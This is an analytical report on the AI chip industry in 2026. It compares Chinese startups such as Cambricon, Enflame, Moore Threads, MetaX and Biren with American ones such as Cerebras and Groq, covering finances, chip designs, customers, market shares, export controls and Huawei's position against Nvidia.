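Enflame has depended more on a single backer than the other four startups have. Zhao Lidong and Zhang Yalin, both formerly of AMD, founded it in 2018, and the internet company Tencent invested early. Its first chip appeared in 2019. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made it on a 12 nm process, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Chinese AI chip developer Enflame raises $912M in IPO*. Enflame sold Tencent about 30,000 units of its second generation, and its third had reached 160,000 units by September 2026, according to Zhao, whom Chi (2026) quotes in *China's four GPU chipmakers become public companies* in the state-run Global Times. The company's listing on 11 September raised 6.119 billion yuan. Small investors applied for 6,109 times as many shares as Enflame had first set aside for them, and the price rose 179% on the first day.

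Smaller companies have followed. Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai GPU designer founded in 2015, listed in Hong Kong six days after Biren. Denglin, from Suzhou, began trading there on 10 November 2026. It raised HK$1.41 billion by selling shares at HK$231, the bottom of its price range, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU maker Denglin Technology raises HK$1.41 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Investors had become much choosier in the two months since Enflame's debut.

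### Revenue, research and profit

All five companies are growing very fast, but only Cambricon makes a large profit from selling chips.

| Company, 2026 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Growth on a year earlier | Net profit (billion yuan) | Profit without one-off items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon, nine months | 9.53 | 107% | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| Moore Threads, nine months | 3.29 | 319% | 0.04 | −0.13 |
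| MetaX, nine months | 2.82 | 128% | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Enflame, nine months | 2.33 | 332% | −0.75 | −0.76 |
| Biren, six months | 1.24 | 1,998% | −0.38 | −0.34 (company's own adjustment) |

Cambricon's figures come from its stock exchange filing, *2026年第三季度报告* (寒武纪, 2026). The filing lists 123 million yuan of government subsidies as one-off income, equal to about 3% of profit, so such grants don't explain the company's profit. Cambricon also benefits from tax relief and from policies that keep Nvidia out of part of the market, which the subsidy figure doesn't include.

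MetaX's headline profit overstates how well its chip business is doing. Its profit of 639 million yuan for the first three quarters includes 543 million yuan of gains on financial assets, according to 凤凰网's *沐曦股份前三季度扭亏赚6.39亿元，近六成来自金融资产收益* (2026). MetaX attributes its profit partly to larger investments in companies along its supply chain. These holdings gained an estimated 926 million yuan in the first half of the year and lost 383 million in the third quarter. The chip business went from a loss of 49 million yuan in the first half to a profit of 308 million in the third quarter.

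Biren's results need a similar correction. Its loss shrank from 1.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to 377 million a year later, as 凤凰网's *壁仞科技发布2026年上半年财报* (2026) reports. But before Biren listed, some investors could sell their shares back to the company. Accounting rules treated that right as a debt, and changes in its value produced large paper losses until the right lapsed on listing. After Biren's adjustments for such items, the loss fell only from 552 million to 337 million yuan. Revenue grew twentyfold, but from just 59 million yuan, because Biren delivered most of its high-end products in the second half of 2025, according to IT之家's *国产GPU厂商壁仞科技预告2026上半年营收暴涨超18倍* (2026).

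Moore Threads said in its prospectus that it expected to make a profit in 2027 at the earliest. It made a small one in the third quarter of 2026, even without one-off items, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). Enflame lost 122 million yuan in the same quarter and still does not expect to make a profit until 2027, according to 华尔街见闻's *燧原科技：第三季度净利润亏损1.22亿元* (2026).

In nine months, Moore Threads spent 1.34 billion yuan on research (41% of its revenue) and Cambricon spent 1.23 billion (13%). Biren spent 804 million yuan in six months (65%). At these rates, the three companies together spend about 5 billion yuan ($750 million) a year on research, compared with the $12.9 billion Nvidia spent in the year to January 2025.

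### Different technical bets

Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Iluvatar and Denglin make GPUs. A GPU has thousands of small cores that can run almost any program, with extra circuits for matrix arithmetic. Cambricon and Enflame make specialised AI processors, which give more of the silicon to matrix arithmetic and move data along paths planned in advance. A specialised processor can do more computation in the same chip area, which helps a company limited to an older process node. It is also riskier, because model developers keep inventing new operations and the hardware may handle some of them badly.

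Moore Threads targets the widest range of markets of the five. It calls its products "full-function" GPUs because they render graphics and run scientific simulations as well as AI, and it sells to both consumers and data centres. But the graphics circuits take up silicon that AI customers don't need.

The companies also take different approaches to CUDA, Nvidia's software layer. Most existing GPU programs call functions in CUDA's libraries. Moore Threads and MetaX offer their own versions of many of these functions, so customers can recompile a program for their chips without rewriting it. But the fastest parts of a program are usually tuned to the memory and core layout of a particular Nvidia chip, so engineers have to retune them by hand. Nvidia also changes CUDA constantly, so companies that copy it have to keep updating their versions.

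Cambricon and Enflame ask customers to use the companies' own software, and Biren has its own programming platform. This was a bigger handicap a few years ago. Most developers now write models in PyTorch, a framework that sits above CUDA, and serve them with open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang. If a chip company connects its software to these, many customers never use the lower layer directly. According to *摩尔线程2026年第三季度营收达15.5亿元，同比增长1773.9%* (杨, 2026), Moore Threads says that both programs officially support its chips and that new models from DeepSeek and four other Chinese developers run on them from the day of release. The article follows the company's own account, and making a model run is much easier than making it run fast.

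| Chip | Type | Software | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | Specialised AI processor | Neuware, its own | Main product behind the ByteDance orders |
| Moore Threads MTT S5000 | GPU with graphics | MUSA, accepts much CUDA code | 80 GB of memory, 1.6 TB per second |
| MetaX C600 | GPU for computing | MXMACA, accepts much CUDA code | 144 GB of memory |
| Biren BR166 | GPU for computing | BIRENSUPA, its own | Two dies in one package |
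| Enflame L600 | Specialised AI processor | TopsRider, its own | 144 GB of memory, 3.6 TB per second |

Enflame gave the L600 figures when it launched the chip. Deutscher's figures, 114 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3.6 *terabits* per second, look like misprints, because a single stack of the chip's HBM3 memory is faster than that. Even the L600 reads data at less than half the speed of Nvidia's B300, and the S5000 reads it at a fifth of the B300's speed. Cambricon has published little about the Siyuan 590, so a full comparison would have to rely on leaks and resellers' data sheets.

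Chinese buyers increasingly judge suppliers on whole clusters. In the first half of 2026, competition moved from the specifications of single cards to networking, software and complete installations, according to 中金在线's *国产AI芯片份额攀升 市场竞争转向系统级能力* (2026). Enflame's oldest chips still run in a 1,000-card cluster at Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. Moore Threads plans to build a 100,000-card cluster with JD Cloud, the computing arm of the retailer JD.com, for both training and inference (running finished models for users).

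Zhao argues that Biren succeeded by concentrating on inference instead of promising to dominate frontier training. Inference suits weaker chips because an operator can split the work among many small groups of chips, and a failure in one group doesn't stop the others. Li (2026) makes the same distinction between inference and frontier training for the whole market in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

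### Who buys the chips

Enflame and Cambricon, the two specialised-processor companies, have each relied on a single customer for most of their revenue. Tencent accounted for more than 83% of Enflame's revenue in 2025 and was its largest shareholder after the listing, with 17.95% of the shares. One client supplied roughly 80% of Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025, and the top five supplied 94%. Chinese media identify the largest client as ByteDance, which pre-ordered about 200,000 Siyuan 590 chips, according to a Caixin report that Peddie cites. Cambricon hasn't disclosed whether its customer base has broadened since.

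An anchor buyer provides revenue, and its engineers also find faults in a new chip's software by running real work on it, which improves the product for later customers. But revenue from a customer that owns a large stake is weaker evidence of quality than revenue from an unrelated buyer. Tencent, for example, has a financial reason to help Enflame succeed, as well as a reason to want an alternative to Nvidia. Moore Threads has the most varied customer list, with cloud companies, AI developers, telecom operators, computing centres and research institutes, though it doesn't disclose each group's share of revenue.

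The Chinese government also pushes buyers towards domestic chips. Companies need approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow (劉, 2026, *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*). Peddie describes a government list of approved AI hardware that includes Huawei and Cambricon. Nvidia was not on it in the spring of 2026. Such a list favours Cambricon over the four dragons as well as over Nvidia.

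Alibaba and Baidu are in some ways harder rivals for the startups than Nvidia. Their chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin, can sell to their parents' cloud businesses, which gives them a guaranteed first customer and a place to test new designs, and leaves fewer orders for the startups. But Tencent and ByteDance compete with Alibaba in cloud computing and AI models, so they have good reason not to depend on its chips. Peddie expects Alibaba itself to become a significant customer of Cambricon, which suggests that T-Head can't supply everything Alibaba wants.

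### Shares of the Chinese market

Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI chips in China in 2025, or 41% of the market, according to IDC figures reported by Reuters and cited by Peddie. Huawei accounted for about 812,000 of them and Cambricon for an estimated 116,000. Nvidia's share was below 60%, down from a peak of around 95% before the US export controls.

Nvidia's share of China's data center AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *IDC：本土对手崛起 英伟达在华数据中心AI芯片份额降至34%* (2026), which relays IDC figures reported by Reuters. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000 and took 28% of the market. T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. Nine of the eleven Chinese companies that IDC tracks shipped more chips than a year earlier. Reuters did not give shares for Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren or Enflame.

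These shares imply a total of about 2 million chips in six months. The 2025 figures imply about 4 million for the full year, so the market hardly grew in units. Chinese companies mostly replaced sales that Nvidia lost. China's total computing power may still have grown, but IDC doesn't break down Nvidia's share by product or say whether it includes advanced chips such as the B200 and B300.

Specialised processors have sold better than Chinese GPUs so far. IDC counted 1.016 million non-GPU accelerators in the first half of 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Subtracting these and Nvidia's chips from the total leaves only about 300,000 other GPUs sold in China, including any from AMD. Huawei's size, not just the technology, explains much of this lead. Still, at least five Chinese startups are competing for the rest of the GPU segment.

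Cambricon's 5% share in IDC's figures comes to about 100,000 chips in the first half of 2026. To meet its target of 500,000 for the year, it would have to ship about four times as many in the second half. That looks out of reach, because its revenue rose only 13.5% from the second quarter to the third, according to 中国证券报's *国产AI芯片龙头，业绩同比增长147%，存货超百亿元* (2026). Cambricon also aims for at least 100 billion yuan of revenue from 2026 to 2028 in total. Its first-half revenue was roughly 60,000 yuan ($9,000) per chip, based on IDC's share. At that rate, it would have to sell nearly 1.7 million chips in three years. Peddie says the main limits on output are SMIC's low yields on comparable chips and the supply of HBM.

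### Healthy competition or too many companies?

One argument for having many companies is that nobody yet knows which designs will work best on Chinese processes. Specialised processors may win because they use silicon more efficiently, or GPUs may win because they are easier to adapt as models change. Five or more companies can test these ideas at once, and private shareholders bear much of the loss when one fails. Competition also protects buyers. Huawei sells cloud services, so a Chinese cloud company with no other supplier would have to buy its chips from a rival.

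Yang Delong, an economist at the fund manager First Seafront, told the Global Times that only companies able to turn research and orders into lasting profit would secure a place in the industry. If he is right, the number of competitors will fall. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast that those two companies will dominate the country's AI servers, which would leave the others to serve niches or merge.

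The argument against having many chip startups is that they duplicate work before their chips reach customers. Each new design needs its own production trials and its own set of masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine projects onto the wafer. Every trial uses up wafers, even when the foundry has too few good ones. Each company also has to adapt every important model to its own chips.

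The companies' accounts show how hard they are competing for supplies. Between the start of 2026 and the end of September, Cambricon's inventory grew from 4.94 billion yuan to 11.67 billion, and its advance payments to suppliers grew from 0.75 billion to 3.04 billion, according to 李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%*. MetaX had prepaid 2.31 billion yuan, equal to 82% of its revenue for the nine months, and Moore Threads had prepaid 2.60 billion, according to its third-quarter accounts. Together, the three had prepaid about 8 billion yuan for goods that suppliers hadn't delivered.

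Moore Threads also held 3.36 billion yuan of inventory, and says it is expanding production and building strategic stocks. The chips it sold in the first nine months cost 1.52 billion yuan to make. If its profit margin held steady, the inventory would cover about 14 months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Stockpiling is prudent if supplies might stop, but one company may be holding memory or wafers that another could use immediately, and some of the stock will lose value if a new chip makes the old one obsolete.

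Suppliers have gained from tight supply. Enflame's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, fell to 32.15% in the first nine months of 2026. Zhao Lidong blamed rising material prices, according to 金融界's *燧原科技：若经营不受不可抗力重大影响，预计2027年合并报表盈利* (2026). Tang Wei, Enflame's finance chief, told investors that tight supply forces the company to pay early for stock while its customers pay late. Moore Threads' margin fell by about eight percentage points to 53.7%, but lower selling prices could also explain the drop, and the company gave no breakdown by product.

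Skilled engineers are also scarce. In October 2026 MetaX proposed selling shares to 876 employees at 272.52 yuan each, compared with a market price of 450 yuan at the end of the month, according to 凤凰网's *暴跌超50%！1800亿GPU巨头，最新财报来了* (2026). The plan depends on the company reaching 6 billion yuan of revenue in 2027. Several of these companies have founders who came from AMD or Nvidia, and they now have to keep the next generation of designers from leaving for one another's firms.

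Merging the startups wouldn't give China more wafers. It would help only if the scarce wafers and memory then went into better chips, or if less of that supply was wasted on trials. So the argument against splitting supply among startups is strongest for companies with similar products, such as the GPU designers with CUDA-compatible software, and weaker for Cambricon and Enflame, which are at least testing different designs. Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu already have so much of the Chinese market that the startups can't be the main reason supply is short.

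### After the November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS issued a rule tightening licensing for foundries and packaging companies that work on advanced chips from designers it hasn't approved. Biren responded that it had already replaced the affected components and services with domestic or in-house ones, and it now buys both manufacturing and packaging in China. Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame said production was continuing as planned and that they were working with several domestic suppliers. These statements appear in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*.

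Such assurances are hard to test from outside, and a company with falling shares has an incentive to offer them. Enflame said it was *developing* cloud chips on a domestic supply chain, which is a weaker claim than Biren's. Even if every company has found a domestic supplier, many share the same ones, so a designer that loses a foreign foundry has to compete for capacity with a Chinese foundry's existing customers. An industry analyst told Yicai that even companies with enough orders might have to rethink how much manufacturing capacity they could get and when.

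Shares in Biren, Iluvatar, MetaX and Moore Threads all fell after the announcement. On 25 November the first three reached their lowest prices since listing, then recovered slightly the next day. The rule can't explain the whole decline, because MetaX had already fallen 56%, from a high of 1,033 yuan in July to 450 yuan at the end of October. That price was still more than four times its offer price and valued the company at nearly 50 times its annualized 2026 revenue, so even modest doubts about future supply could lower it sharply.

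The listings have at least left the companies with cash. Enflame had 7.43 billion yuan at the end of September. MetaX had 3.88 billion, down from 6.72 billion at the start of the year. Moore Threads had 5.39 billion after its operations used 3.31 billion in nine months. At that rate its cash would last about 15 months, unless it can sell its inventory.

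## American AI chip startups: Cerebras, Groq and their rivals

American chip startups compete with Nvidia in its home market, where no government list steers buyers away from Nvidia's chips. Most look for a task that Nvidia's GPUs do slowly or expensively. Cerebras and Groq, the two best known, set out to make models answer faster. Cerebras went public in May 2026 and raised $6.4 billion. Groq licensed its technology to Nvidia in December 2025, and its founder and its president went to work there.

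### How Cerebras uses a whole wafer

Cerebras, a Californian company that Andrew Feldman and four colleagues started in 2016, makes a single chip from a whole wafer instead of cutting it into dies. It worked with TSMC on a way to run wires across the gaps between neighbouring dies, so that they act as one processor. The chip is a square about 21.5 cm on each side. The current version, the WSE-3, has 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory, and TSMC makes it on a 5 nm process.

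A chip as large as Cerebras's WSE-3 will always have defects. At 0.001 defects per square millimetre, a plausible rate for a mature TSMC node, its 46,225 mm² would contain about 46 defects. The yield formula then gives a probability of exp(−46), effectively zero, that a chip has none. Cerebras gets around this by making each core tiny, about 0.05 mm², and adding spares. It finds the faulty cores, switches them off and routes data around them. A defect that could ruin a whole GPU die therefore disables only one of about 900,000 cores. In its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras wrote that memory makers had used this approach before but that, to its knowledge, no processor company had. This slightly overstates the novelty, because GPU makers also disable faulty cores, though nobody else has sold a processor on this scale.

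Cerebras's speed comes from keeping a model's weights on the wafer in SRAM, a faster type of memory built from the same transistors as the cores. A GPU has to fetch the weights from HBM for every token. A model with 40 billion 8-bit weights takes up 40 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 reads 8 trillion bytes per second, so it takes 5 milliseconds to read all the weights once and can generate at most 200 tokens per second for a single user. The WSE-3 can read its memory 2,625 times as fast, so the same pass takes about two millionths of a second.

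In practice the advantage is far smaller, because the cores also need time for arithmetic, each layer of the model has to wait for the one before, and GPU operators can split a model over several chips to combine their bandwidth. Cerebras advertises answers up to 15 times faster than leading GPU systems on open models, citing tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Cerebras (2026) reported in August that it could run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second, roughly a page of text every second. Speed matters most for AI agents, which work through long chains of steps. An agent writing 100,000 tokens in sequence would take a little over two minutes at 750 tokens per second, compared with 33 minutes at 50.

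SRAM needs much more silicon than HBM to store the same amount of data. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fill 23 of Cerebras's wafers, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. Six B200 GPUs could hold the same weights, and their 12 dies would take up less than a quarter of one wafer. This comparison exaggerates the cost, because the 23 wafers can also do far more arithmetic than the six GPUs, but it shows why Cerebras has to charge a premium and keep its machines busy.

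In return, Cerebras doesn't need HBM, TSMC's advanced packaging or TSMC's 3 nm process, all of which are in short supply. A Chinese company could get around the HBM shortage the same way, but it would need even more wafers from SMIC, which are also scarce.

### From Abu Dhabi to OpenAI

For most of its history Cerebras had very few customers. In 2024, G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, supplied 85% of its revenue. In 2025 G42's share fell to 24%, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, supplied another 62%. Cerebras treats the two as related parties in its prospectus, so it still depended on one group of buyers for about 86% of its revenue.

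G42 was also an investor in Cerebras, and its stake delayed the company's stock market listing. Cerebras first filed to go public in September 2024, then postponed the offering while US officials reviewed whether the stake could give foreigners access to advanced AI processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras files for IPO*. It withdrew the filing in October 2025.

Two months later, OpenAI signed a contract to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which must deliver it between 2026 and 2028. OpenAI can order another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030. Cerebras values the deal at more than $20 billion, about 40 times its 2025 revenue.

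Besides computing power, OpenAI received a warrant to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing, although it gets all of them only if it buys the full 2,000 megawatts. At the public offering price, those shares were worth $6.2 billion, so the warrant works like a large rebate paid in stock. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest, and waives the interest on anything Cerebras repays in computing power or hardware. If Cerebras misses its delivery dates, OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract, and Cerebras may have to repay the loan immediately.

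The contract also bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to named competitors of OpenAI. This may be the most damaging term for Cerebras, which badly needs more customers. The restriction also means that a startup's invention can give one AI developer an advantage over the others, at least for a while.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, signed a smaller agreement in March 2026. According to The Energy Mag, AWS will split each request between two kinds of chip. Amazon's own Trainium 3 first processes the user's prompt, a step called prefill. Because all the words of the prompt are available at once, the chip can reuse each weight many times, so prefill needs a lot of arithmetic but less bandwidth. The Cerebras machine then writes the answer one token at a time, a step called decoding. Cerebras expects the combination to serve up to five times as many tokens as its machines do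 alone, and has built a similar system with AMD. AWS plans to offer the service in the first quarter of 2027.

### Cerebras on the stock market

Cerebras raised about $1 billion privately in February 2026; Sacra's *Cerebras* gives the valuation as $23 billion. When the company filed again for a public offering in April, Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026) estimated that it would raise $2 billion, as most people expected. In May, it sold shares at $185 each and raised more than three times that amount.

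Cerebras's prospectus made its business look healthier than it was. The company reported a net profit of $238 million for 2025, but that included a $363 million gain from closing out an obligation to sell shares, unrelated to selling chips. Its operations lost $146 million on revenue of $510 million. The $477 million operating loss in the second quarter of 2026 overstated the weakness of the business, because about $377 million of it was stock compensation for employees, much of which the company had to record when it went public.

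Cerebras's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $211 million, up 55% on a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Income from cloud services more than tripled to $142 million, while hardware sales fell from $97 million to $69 million. Cerebras now mostly runs its machines itself and rents them out, so it has to pay for the machines and lease data centres long before customers have paid to use them. Wheatley reported in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (2026) that the company was considering how to raise more money.

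Cerebras had $26 billion of orders at the end of September, about 27 times the revenue it expects for 2026. OpenAI placed a large part of these orders. Microsoft and Oracle have also become customers, but Wheatley notes that the backlog had grown by only about $1 billion since August, which suggests that their deals are small. It is unclear whether Cerebras can fill its orders. In August it had just over 600 megawatts of data centre capacity running or under contract for the end of 2027, less than OpenAI alone has ordered through 2028. Cerebras plans to more than triple its revenue in 2027.

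Investors have become doubtful about Cerebras. Its shares jumped after the November results, but according to Earnings Feed's *CBRS*, they had fallen to $82.67 by 20 November, 55% below the offer price. AWS holds a warrant to buy 2.7 million shares at $100 each, which is now above the market price.

### Groq and its deal with Nvidia

Jonathan Ross, who helped design Google's first TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Like Cerebras, Groq keeps a model's weights in SRAM, but it uses ordinary-sized chips. Each one holds only hundreds of megabytes, as Constellation Research notes. First-generation chips held about 230 megabytes each, so storing a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights took more than 300 of them.

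Splitting a model over hundreds of chips usually wastes time, because chips that finish early have to wait for the others. Groq removed most of that waiting with its compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chips. The compiler fixes the timing of every calculation and transfer before the model runs, so each chip can send a result exactly when another needs it. GlobalFoundries made Groq's first chip on an old 14 nm process, and the chip had no high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Groq's systems still produced answers very quickly. The drawback was that they needed many chips, along with racks, cables and power for them.

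In late December 2025, Groq announced that Nvidia had taken a non-exclusive licence to its inference technology. The company said Ross, president Sunny Madra and other employees would join Nvidia, while Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive, Simon Edwards, and continue to run GroqCloud, its service for renting the chips.

CNBC, citing an interview with a Groq investor, reported that Nvidia's licensing deal with Groq was priced at $20 billion. Groq's previous valuation was close to $7 billion. Nvidia denied that it was acquiring Groq but wouldn't disclose the full scope of the deal, according to ARY News' *Nvidia signs licensing deal with AI rival Groq, hires founder Jonathan Ross* (2025). If the figure is right, Nvidia paid nearly three times Groq's valuation for a licence that lets Groq license the same technology to others.

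American merger law helps explain the structure. Companies generally have to notify regulators before a large acquisition, and an exclusive patent licence can count as one. A non-exclusive licence usually doesn't, although regulators can still investigate it. Nvidia had made a similar deal in September 2025, when it reportedly spent more than $900 million to license technology from Enfabrica, a networking startup, and hire its chief executive.

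In March 2026 Nvidia announced racks of Groq-designed chips that would handle decoding beside its own GPUs, for delivery later in the year. Cerebras has arranged the same division of labour with AWS and AMD. Groq is in a much weaker position. It kept its chips and its cloud service, but the people best able to design the next generation now work for Nvidia, its largest rival. As a private company, Groq doesn't publish accounts that would show how many customers have stayed.

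### Other technical bets

Four more startups illustrate the range of ideas American investors have funded. The table shows where they stood in early 2026.

| Company | What it builds | Largest recent round | Chips with customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etched | A chip that runs only transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots | About $500 million, reported in January 2026 | None announced |
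| MatX | A chip for very large language models, with SRAM for weights and HBM for conversations | $500 million, February 2026 | Planned for 2027 |
| d-Matrix | An inference card that does arithmetic inside its memory circuits | $275 million, November 2025 | Yes |
| Tenstorrent | Programmable processors with cheap graphics memory and open-source software | About $700 million, December 2024 | Yes |

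Etched is taking the biggest risk by designing a chip that runs only transformers. Leaving out the circuits that let a GPU run other kinds of program makes room for more arithmetic units on each die, but the chip could become useless if developers replace the transformer. MatX, whose founders worked on Google's chips, is trying to combine the speed of a Groq or Cerebras design with enough memory for long conversations.

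d-Matrix and Tenstorrent have the advantage of products that customers can test. In d-Matrix's design, the weights barely have to move at all, which saves energy as well as time, but its fast memory is small, as Groq's was. Tenstorrent has set its sights lower on speed. It sells cards for around $1,000 and also licenses its processor designs to other companies, which brings in money without requiring any wafers.

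Etched and MatX have each raised about $500 million in a single round without a chip on the market. The Chinese GPU designer Denglin, which already had products, raised about $180 million when it went public.

### What American startups have that Chinese ones lack

Access to TSMC is the American startups' largest advantage over their Chinese counterparts. An American startup can design for a 5 nm or 3 nm process and expect most of the chips to work. In October 2025, Caixin put the yield of complex AI chips at Chinese foundries below 20%. No American startup has had to rebuild its supply chain as Biren did after losing access to TSMC.

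American companies can also raise more money. Cerebras's public offering raised almost twice as much as those of Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren and Enflame combined. American startups can sell to the world's largest cloud companies and AI developers, whose engineers help them find flaws in their products.

Cerebras is still a smaller business than Cambricon. In the first nine months of 2026, Cerebras had revenue of about $584 million, while Cambricon had roughly $1.4 billion and made a large profit. Moore Threads had about $490 million. The Chinese companies have worse manufacturing but can sell almost any usable chip they get made, because Nvidia's sales in China are restricted. Buyers in the United States can usually choose Nvidia instead, so a startup's chip has to be much better at something to be worth choosing.

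### Competing with Nvidia and the cloud companies

Nvidia's CUDA software is less of an obstacle to these companies than it was. A customer who rents a model from Cerebras sends and receives text in the same format that OpenAI's service uses, and never touches CUDA. Cerebras's engineers adapt each model to the company's chips. They can't support every model at once, and developers often tune new models for Nvidia's chips first.

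Supply is harder to fix, because Nvidia is one of TSMC's largest customers and can commit to huge orders years ahead. Cerebras told investors in May 2026 that it had no formal long-term supply agreement with TSMC, its only foundry, and generally bought from suppliers one order at a time. In August it said it had secured the wafers it needed for continued growth, but did not give a volume or the length of any contract.

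Chip design is also expensive for a small company. Cerebras spent $243 million on research in 2025, almost half its revenue, and has to keep spending at least that much because Nvidia releases faster chips so often. A startup that misses one generation may lose its advantage before its next chip is ready.

Cloud companies' in-house chips may be a bigger threat to most startups than Nvidia. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own chips. They can spread the cost over their own large demand, and they don't need to persuade an outside customer to take a risk on the first version. Google and Amazon also rent their chips to others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was already a major user of Amazon's Trainium when it agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of Google's TPUs. An order that large would have transformed any of the startups described here.

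These cloud companies are also the startups' best potential customers, which gives them a strong negotiating position. AWS will use Cerebras only for the part of the job that Trainium does less well, and could stop if a later Trainium does that part equally well. OpenAI is in a similar position because it is designing its own chip with Broadcom. The startups' products have more often supplemented other companies' accelerators than replaced them, and the market for that is real but much smaller than the one the founders set out to win.

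### Do buyouts weaken competition?

The case against deals like Nvidia's with Groq is that they can weaken competition. Nvidia already dominated the market, and Groq was one of the few companies with a working alternative and a cloud service to sell it through. Other chipmakers can still license the technology, but a licence is worth much less without the engineers who understand it. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that well-funded competitors were buying companies and talent to create closed ecosystems.

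Buyers also sometimes waste the startups they acquire. Intel bought the AI chip startup Nervana in 2016, then bought a second one, Habana, for $2 billion in 2019 and dropped Nervana's chips within weeks. Habana's chips never won much of the market either. Intel wasn't dominant in AI chips and had good reason to want both products to succeed, so an acquisition can destroy a design through bad management as well as through a plan to remove a rival.

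Defenders of these deals argue that few people would start or fund a chip company without them, since venture funds depend on an occasional very large payout. Feldman's career supports this. He and his Cerebras co-founders had worked together at SeaMicro, a server company that AMD bought for $334 million in 2012. AMD shut the SeaMicro business down three years later, but its founders used the money and reputation they had gained from the sale to start Cerebras.

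Etched, MatX and Cerebras raised roughly $2 billion among them within about two months of the Groq deal, which also fits the argument. The timing isn't strong evidence, though. Cerebras had just signed a deal with OpenAI, spending on AI was rising fast, and rounds of that size take months to negotiate, so some of the money would have come without Nvidia's deal with Groq.

Groq also might not have become a serious competitor by itself. It had reportedly cut its 2025 revenue forecast from about $2 billion to $500 million. Nvidia has the foundry capacity and customers to put Groq's design into far more data centres than Groq could have, so users may get faster models sooner. But users will be worse off later if Nvidia has one fewer company forcing it to lower prices or try unfamiliar designs.

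An acquisition's effect on competition depends heavily on the buyer. Amazon bought the Israeli chip startup Annapurna Labs in 2015, and Annapurna's engineers later designed Trainium, which now competes with Nvidia's chips. The sale rewarded the founders and increased the number of serious suppliers. A rule that stopped only the dominant company from buying rivals would still allow most such sales.

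Nvidia can probably pay the most, so shutting it out would likely reduce the payouts that attract investors. But part of what Nvidia pays for may be the removal of a competitor, which doesn't benefit the public, and nobody outside the deal can tell how much of the reported $20 billion that part represents. A healthy stock market would make the problem less pressing by letting founders go public instead of selling. Cerebras went public in May, but its share price since then will make the next founder with an offer from Nvidia more inclined to accept.

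## Huawei and Nvidia: performance, systems and software

Huawei is the largest Chinese seller of AI chips and Nvidia is the largest American one, so how quickly each country's chips improve depends more on these two companies than on any startup.

Huawei made its name in telephone networks and smartphones, and launched its first Ascend AI chip in 2018. Like Nvidia, it designs the chips, the network that links them and the software that runs on them. Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that the company plans to make its money from AI hardware and give most of the software away.

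### Chip against chip

One petaflops is a thousand trillion operations per second. Launches after 2026 are plans.

| Chip | Available | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 0.8 (16-bit) | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
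| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 4 | 8 | – | 14.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 2 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | second half of 2026 | about 17 | about 35 | 288 | 22 |
| Nvidia Feynman | 2028 | – | – | – | – |

The Ascend speeds come from Xu and Epoch AI, and the 960DT's memory figures come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), which cites The Register. Nvidia's Feynman has no firm speed yet, but Epoch AI expects it to use stacked dies made on TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process.

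Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, with the same processor dies but different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and is meant for prefill, the processing of a user's prompt. The 950DT has faster memory for training and for writing the answer. Epoch AI thinks Huawei split the product this way to save its scarce HBM for the work that needs it most. Nvidia's closest product to the 950PR is the RTX Pro 6000, which has the same 4-bit speed and bandwidth but is far from Nvidia's best chip.

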